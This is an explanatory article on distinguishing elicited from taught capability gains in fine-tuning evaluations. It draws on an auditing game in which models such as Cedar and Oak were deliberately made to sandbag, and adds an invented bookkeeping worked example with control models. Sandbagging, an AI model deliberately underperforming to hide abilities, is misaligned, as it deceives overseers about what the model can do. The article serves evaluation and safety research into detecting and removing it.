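Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions and Cedar gained 17. With 198 questions on the test, chance could produce a difference of that size. The team continued to suspect Baobab, and in the end classified two of the five models correctly.

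One worked solution can't teach a model much physics or chemistry, so Baobab's 10-point gain was probably elicited. But nobody had trained Baobab to hide anything, so an elicited gain isn't necessarily evidence of concealment.

The noughts-and-crosses gains were probably taught, even though one example was enough to produce them. The opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstration.

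The second team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a weaker reference model that they knew was not hiding any ability. When it gained 10 points on the puzzles, the team rightly became less confident in the method. It was not a useful comparison on noughts and crosses because it scored 97% before any training, which left little room for improvement.

These results also allow a rough check of the baseline, because Taylor and colleagues could measure how well Cedar did when it wasn't holding back. They had made Cedar from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gave that original model the same kind of training. The table compares Cedar's hidden ability with its gain, and with the gap between its gain and each reference model's:

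| Test | Ability Cedar was hiding | Cedar's gain | Gap from the original 70B model | Gap from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 15 points | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 4 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Hacking exercises | 27 | 28 | 22 | 24 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 17 | 12 | 11 |

On average, the gap from the original model is off by 3 points. The gap from the smaller model is off by about 4 points, and so is Cedar's own gain with nothing subtracted. In these four cases, using the smaller model as a control was no better than using no control.

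Comparing gains with the original model's can also overstate hidden ability. Oak had 13 points of hidden ability on the hacking exercises, but it gained 36 points from training while the original model gained 6. The 30-point difference is more than twice the hidden ability. Oak finished at 64% and the original at 63%, so the training may also have restored ability that Oak had lost during its preparation.

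This is only a loose test of the baseline. The team chose the demonstration separately for each model, so the data wasn't identical. It also chose whichever checkpoint scored best on the test itself, which makes every gain look somewhat larger than it was.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task to remove any sandbagging, because removing it proved easier than detecting it. They caution that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the kind they created.

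### A worked example with 500 demonstrations

An evaluator could practise the method on a harmless task, such as finding the wrong entry in a page of accounts. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears as both a debit and a credit. Each page has 20 entries, one of them wrong, so guessing scores 5%. The 500 demonstrations name the wrong entry and explain the mistake. The 1,000 test pages are written by different bookkeepers from those in the demonstrations, so a model can't find the errors by learning the first group's habits. Everything in this example is invented, including the models and their scores.

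The target has 32 billion parameters. The evaluator chooses three controls: a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, a 32-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, and a checkpoint from 70% of the way through the target's pretraining.

The skill in question is finding errors. The evaluator treats arithmetic and the rules for debits and credits as prerequisites, and tests all four models on them using tables in the same format as the demonstrations.

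The evaluator next chooses training settings by giving each model 12 trial runs on 400 of the demonstrations, with different learning rates and numbers of passes. The evaluator keeps the settings that do best on the other 100, then trains the model on all 500 with five different seeds. Five more runs use only 20 demonstrations, because a latent skill often appears after very few. The evaluator doesn't use the test pages to choose the settings.

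Before the final runs, the evaluator writes down how to interpret the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. Here the rules are:

- A control is prepared if it scores within 5 points of the target on both prerequisites.
- If a prepared control gains at least three quarters as much as the target, the data can supply most of the improvement.
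- If a prepared control gains less than a quarter as much, the target probably relied on something it already had.
- Any result in between is unresolved, as is one where some runs succeed and others fail.
- An unprepared control gives only a tentative upper limit on the elicited gain.

The average scores are:

| Model | Arithmetic | Debits and credits | Before | After 20 demonstrations | After 500 | Gain from 500 | Gap |
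|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 96% | 94% | 12% | 44% | 62% | 50 points | |
| Smaller model | 80% | 61% | 8% | 9% | 20% | 12 points | 38 points |
| Older model | 94% | 91% | 10% | 14% | 55% | 45 points | 5 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | 95% | 92% | 11% | 13% | 33% | 22 points | 28 points |

The smaller model is 33 points behind the target on debits and credits, so it may not have understood the explanations. Its result may therefore be weaker evidence of elicitation than it looks. Under the rules, the 38-point gap is only a tentative upper limit, which the evaluator could try to lower by teaching the smaller model bookkeeping first.

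The older model is prepared, and it made 90% of the target's gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 5-point gap has a 95% interval of about −1 to 11. Even at the upper end, the older model gained more than three quarters as much as the target. It also improved by only 4 points with 20 demonstrations and by another 41 with the full set, which looks more like learning than elicitation of a latent skill. So 500 demonstrations are probably enough to teach most of the skill to a model that knows arithmetic and bookkeeping.

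The target, however, gained 32 of its 50 points from the first 20 demonstrations, so it seems not to have needed most of the teaching. It may already have been able to find errors, or it may learn bookkeeping from fewer examples for some other reason.

The earlier checkpoint gives the ambiguous result. Its average gain is 44% of the target's, but no run came close to that average. Three runs finished at 15%, 17% and 18%, and the other two at 57% and 58%. An evaluator who did only one run would have found a gap between the checkpoint and the target of either about 45 points or about 4.

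The two successful runs show that these demonstrations can bring the checkpoint almost to the target's level, but not whether they elicit the skill or teach it. The checkpoint shares 70% of the target's pretraining, so it may already have had some of the skill, which training brings out only in some runs. It may also have had none, in which case training teaches the skill only in some runs. All five runs with 20 demonstrations failed, which is consistent with both explanations because 20 may be too few to bring out a weak skill. More seeds would give a better estimate of how often training succeeds but wouldn't settle the question, so the evaluator should report it as unresolved.

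### Cost and access

Training compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so training the target and these three controls takes about 3.2 times as much compute as training the target alone. The extra compute is manageable with 500 demonstrations, but it is a much greater obstacle for RL on the scale of the gpt-oss tests, and Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity to give every comparison model the same training. An evaluator with a small compute budget could train the controls only if the target gains enough to matter, provided they have already fixed the rules for interpreting the controls.

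Staff time may run out before computing power does. In the auditing game, the second team had 80 person-hours for the stage that allowed training. It managed to train only four of the five models, and none of them on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues believe the missing runs would probably have exposed Oak and cleared one of the innocent models.

Outside evaluators also struggle to get suitable controls. Developers of closed models rarely give evaluators earlier checkpoints, and may have withdrawn older models. Taylor and colleagues note that auditors might have a checkpoint from before a model's later training, but probably not an equally capable version they know to be innocent. The original 70B model, which gave the most accurate gaps for Cedar, is therefore the sort of control a real auditor would lack. A developer could run the comparison itself and give the auditor all the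 scores.

An evaluator who has the target's weights but no good control can get some evidence about whether a gain was taught or elicited from the number of parameters that training has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that the share of the improvement recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as this number grows. The paper suggests this relationship might help distinguish elicitation from teaching, but doesn't present it as an established test.

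For a truly dangerous task, each control model that learns the task is another dangerous model the evaluator has to keep secure. Attackers could also learn from the published result that an older model and a particular kind of dataset are enough to gain the capability.

### Why a taught skill can be just as dangerous

A developer shouldn't dismiss a high score just because the fine-tuning data taught the skill. Someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to care whether fine-tuning taught the skill or elicited it. Needing 500 demonstrations isn't much of a barrier either. At half an hour each, an expert could write them in 250 hours, and a capable model may be able to write some of them, as o3 did for OpenAI's protocol data.

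This objection is correct when the baseline is used to measure risk, but not when it is used to explain a gain. Suppose a target and a control both rise from 0% to 90% on a test of a dangerous skill. The gap between them is zero, but both models are now dangerous. If the target rises from 5% to 15% while the control stays at 5%, the whole gain may be elicited, but the target still fails most of the test.

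To estimate what attackers could do, evaluators need the target model's score after the best fine-tuning an attacker could manage. Redwood Research describes this kind of elicitation as setting an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model. The bound holds whether fine-tuning taught the capability or elicited it, but only if the evaluator tries at least as hard as the attacker would, with data at least as good.

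Knowing the source of a gain can still help in choosing a response. If finding errors in accounts were dangerous and the older model were already public, withholding the target would do little to stop people who had 500 demonstrations. Restricting access to the demonstrations might do more. But people with only 20 demonstrations would reach 14% with the older model and 44% with the target, so releasing the target would help them most.
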